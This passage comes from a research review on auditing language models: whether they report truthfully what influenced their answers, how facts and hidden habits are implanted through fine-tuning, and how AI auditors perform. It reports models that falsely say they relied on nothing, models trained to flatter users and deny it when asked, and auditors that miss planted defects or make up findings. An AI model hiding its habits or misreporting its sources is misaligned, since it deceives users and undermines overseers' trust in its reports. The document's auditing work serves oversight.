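A statement by Opus 5.5 that it relied on nothing lowers the chance of influence only from 10% to about 9%, so it gives the user almost no information. Such statements from the other eleven frontier models were little more informative.

The last row shows that models can learn to do this. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on its own answers, changing only the final line to match the result of the reruns. Training it to admit the influence in its reasoning didn't work, because the admission rarely reached the final answer. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting tool results, while training on suggestions, passages, tool results and other AIs' answers made it better at crediting all four. Even then, it hardly improved at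 crediting notes in the system prompt.

Afendulev and colleagues studied how a model reports the source of its answer. After the model had answered from a document, they replaced the document in its working memory with another one, and the reported source never changed. When they copied in the internal state from a run in which the model had answered the same question from a different source, the report always changed to match. The model therefore uses a trace left from when it answered, rather than just rereading the document.

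This doesn't make the reports accurate, since the researchers kept only runs in which the model had first reported the expected source. The trace may also record whether a relevant document was present rather than whether the model needed it. The researchers' models reported "context" when a document said that the capital of France is Paris, which the models could recall without the document. Under Zhou and colleagues' rerun test, that report would be a false attribution.

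Reports about training are a separate matter, because the model normally has no record of which document a fact came from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Cite Pretrain* that models can answer correctly and still invent the citation. They gave each training document an identifier and trained models to cite it. Training in both directions, from document to fact and from fact to document, worked better than adding the identifier at the end of each document, and raised citation precision by up to 30 points. The gap resembles the one-way recall of fine-tuned facts. The method helps only if the developer sets it up before training.

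Models can sometimes name a claim that fine-tuning implanted, but this is because the training made the claim more likely to come up in any answer, not because they recognise it as false. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on something false, some mentioned the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker almost removed this tendency to mention the claim.

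### How often auditors find what someone planted

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* comes closest to a recent audit of implanted facts. This 2026 study used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents about five subjects. Examining differences in internal activity recovered only the rough subject, along the lines of "the model appears to know something about baking", while comparing the models' output probabilities recovered implanted facts word for word, including names and numbers.

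This second method is promising for outside auditors because it needs less access to the model. But it also turned up an invented character, Elena Rodriguez, in four unrelated sets of documents, because the AI that wrote them kept reusing her. An auditor would have to separate such incidental details from the claims that matter. The result also concerns narrow fine-tuning on thousands of similar documents, which leaves strong traces in a model. In Slocum and colleagues' models, just asking about "surprising beliefs" often revealed the claim, since the synthetic documents were full of words expressing surprise.

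Other exercises hide behaviours instead of facts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with habits, such as flattering users, that the models don't admit to when asked directly. An AI investigator found the habits more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations. Some newer audit tools are trained to explain models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single add-on across many models with known habits, so that a new model fitted with it can describe its own habits. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a model to answer questions about internal activity, and it matches or beats earlier tools on audit tests. It isn't clear how well either tool would find one false fact among millions of true ones.

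AI auditors can be unreliable even when the error is in plain text. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested auditors that reviewed work by a chain of AI agents, some of which contained a planted defect. It reports these results for two chains.

| What the auditor reviewed | GPT-4.1 Mini chain: claimed a defect | Claude Haiku 4.5 chain: claimed a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a defect | 42% | 40% |
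| Clean work, but an agent had raised a false alarm | 35% | 75% |
| Clean work, no alarm | 0% | 0% |

The auditors missed more than half of the defects and often repeated false alarms. When an earlier version of the instructions stated that there was a defect, they agreed in 62% and 83% of the clean cases that had no alarm. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model made up absurdities when it had too many documents to check for planted ones. Any audit by AI should therefore include clean cases, and its instructions shouldn't state that there is a defect.

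### What an auditor can do

Tracing is too uncertain to replace tests of behaviour, and most of the useful tests need no access to the weights.

After every fine-tune or edit, an auditor can repeat a fixed set of questions that the earlier version answered correctly. This check is useful because models tested by Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues lost old facts while learning new ones. The set should include facts the model only sometimes gets right and names that resemble those in the new data, because both were damaged most. Running the questions takes little compute, but a small set gives an imprecise estimate. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about five percentage points with 229 questions and under two with 2,000. The test misses damage to anything outside the set, and a single round can overstate the lasting loss, since recall sometimes recovers with further training.

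For facts that matter, testing recall isn't enough. The reversal experiments and the smart-oven tasks are good reasons to ask each question backwards, in other formats and through a task that depends on the answer, and then to argue against the answer. These checks take more work, because someone has to write the tasks and judge free responses. They also can't expose a well-implanted falsehood, so the auditor needs an outside source to catch one.

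Systems that use retrieval or tools should log where each claim came from, including whether the model itself wrote the record earlier. Such a log would have exposed the guess in the customer example. Logging requires little more than storage, but it shows only what the model received, not what it used. To find out what the model used, the auditor can remove a passage and ask the question again, as Zhou and colleagues did with suggestions. Testing five passages with four reruns each takes 20 extra answers per question. Removing one passage at a time can also miss the influence of a false claim that appears on two pages, because taking away either page may leave the answer unchanged. The auditor should therefore group pages that make the same claim and remove each group together.

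To measure how easily a tool can override a model's correct answers, the auditor can deliberately feed in wrong results, as Yang and Varlamov and their colleagues did. The test counts only questions the model can answer without the tool. If the true override rate is about 35%, the auditor needs roughly 350 such questions to estimate it to within five percentage points. Finding them takes about 640 questions if the model knows 55% of the answers. The test should use the real tool and instructions, mix in correct results, and run where no planted error can reach a user or a memory store. It reveals little about how the model responds to kinds of error that weren't planted.

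Auditors can use the same test to check whether a model discloses conflicts, because they know where every conflict is. Requiring a model to report conflicts takes one sentence in the prompt, but models given wrong tool results rarely warned the user, and most of the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested named fewer than a third of the suggestions that had changed their answers. Auditors can therefore infer very little from the absence of a warning until they have measured how often the model discloses known conflicts.

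### Whether route labels create false confidence

One objection is that labels such as "from search" or "from memory" may do more harm than good, because people may take them as a mark of quality. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user could read "relied on: none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. Even an accurate label can mislead, as when a search returns a false page or a tool returns an old guess.

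A label for how the model acquired a fact can help an auditor choose the next test, even if it doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If the answer came from a retrieved page, the auditor should check the page and ask again without it. If it came from fine-tuning, the auditor should ask about the fact in reverse and retest older facts with similar names. To check a tool result, the auditor should use a second, independent tool. For an answer from pretraining, the best options are to reword the question and look for an outside source. Without a label, the auditor would have to run all of these tests or guess which ones apply.

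This reply is a good one for auditors, who can run the tests, but it does little for ordinary users, who see only the label. It also depends on the label being right, since a wrong label leads auditors to run the wrong test. A label written by the software that fetched the page is much safer to rely on than one written by the model. How users respond to either kind of label seems to be unsettled, and Zhou and colleagues leave that question to a future study.
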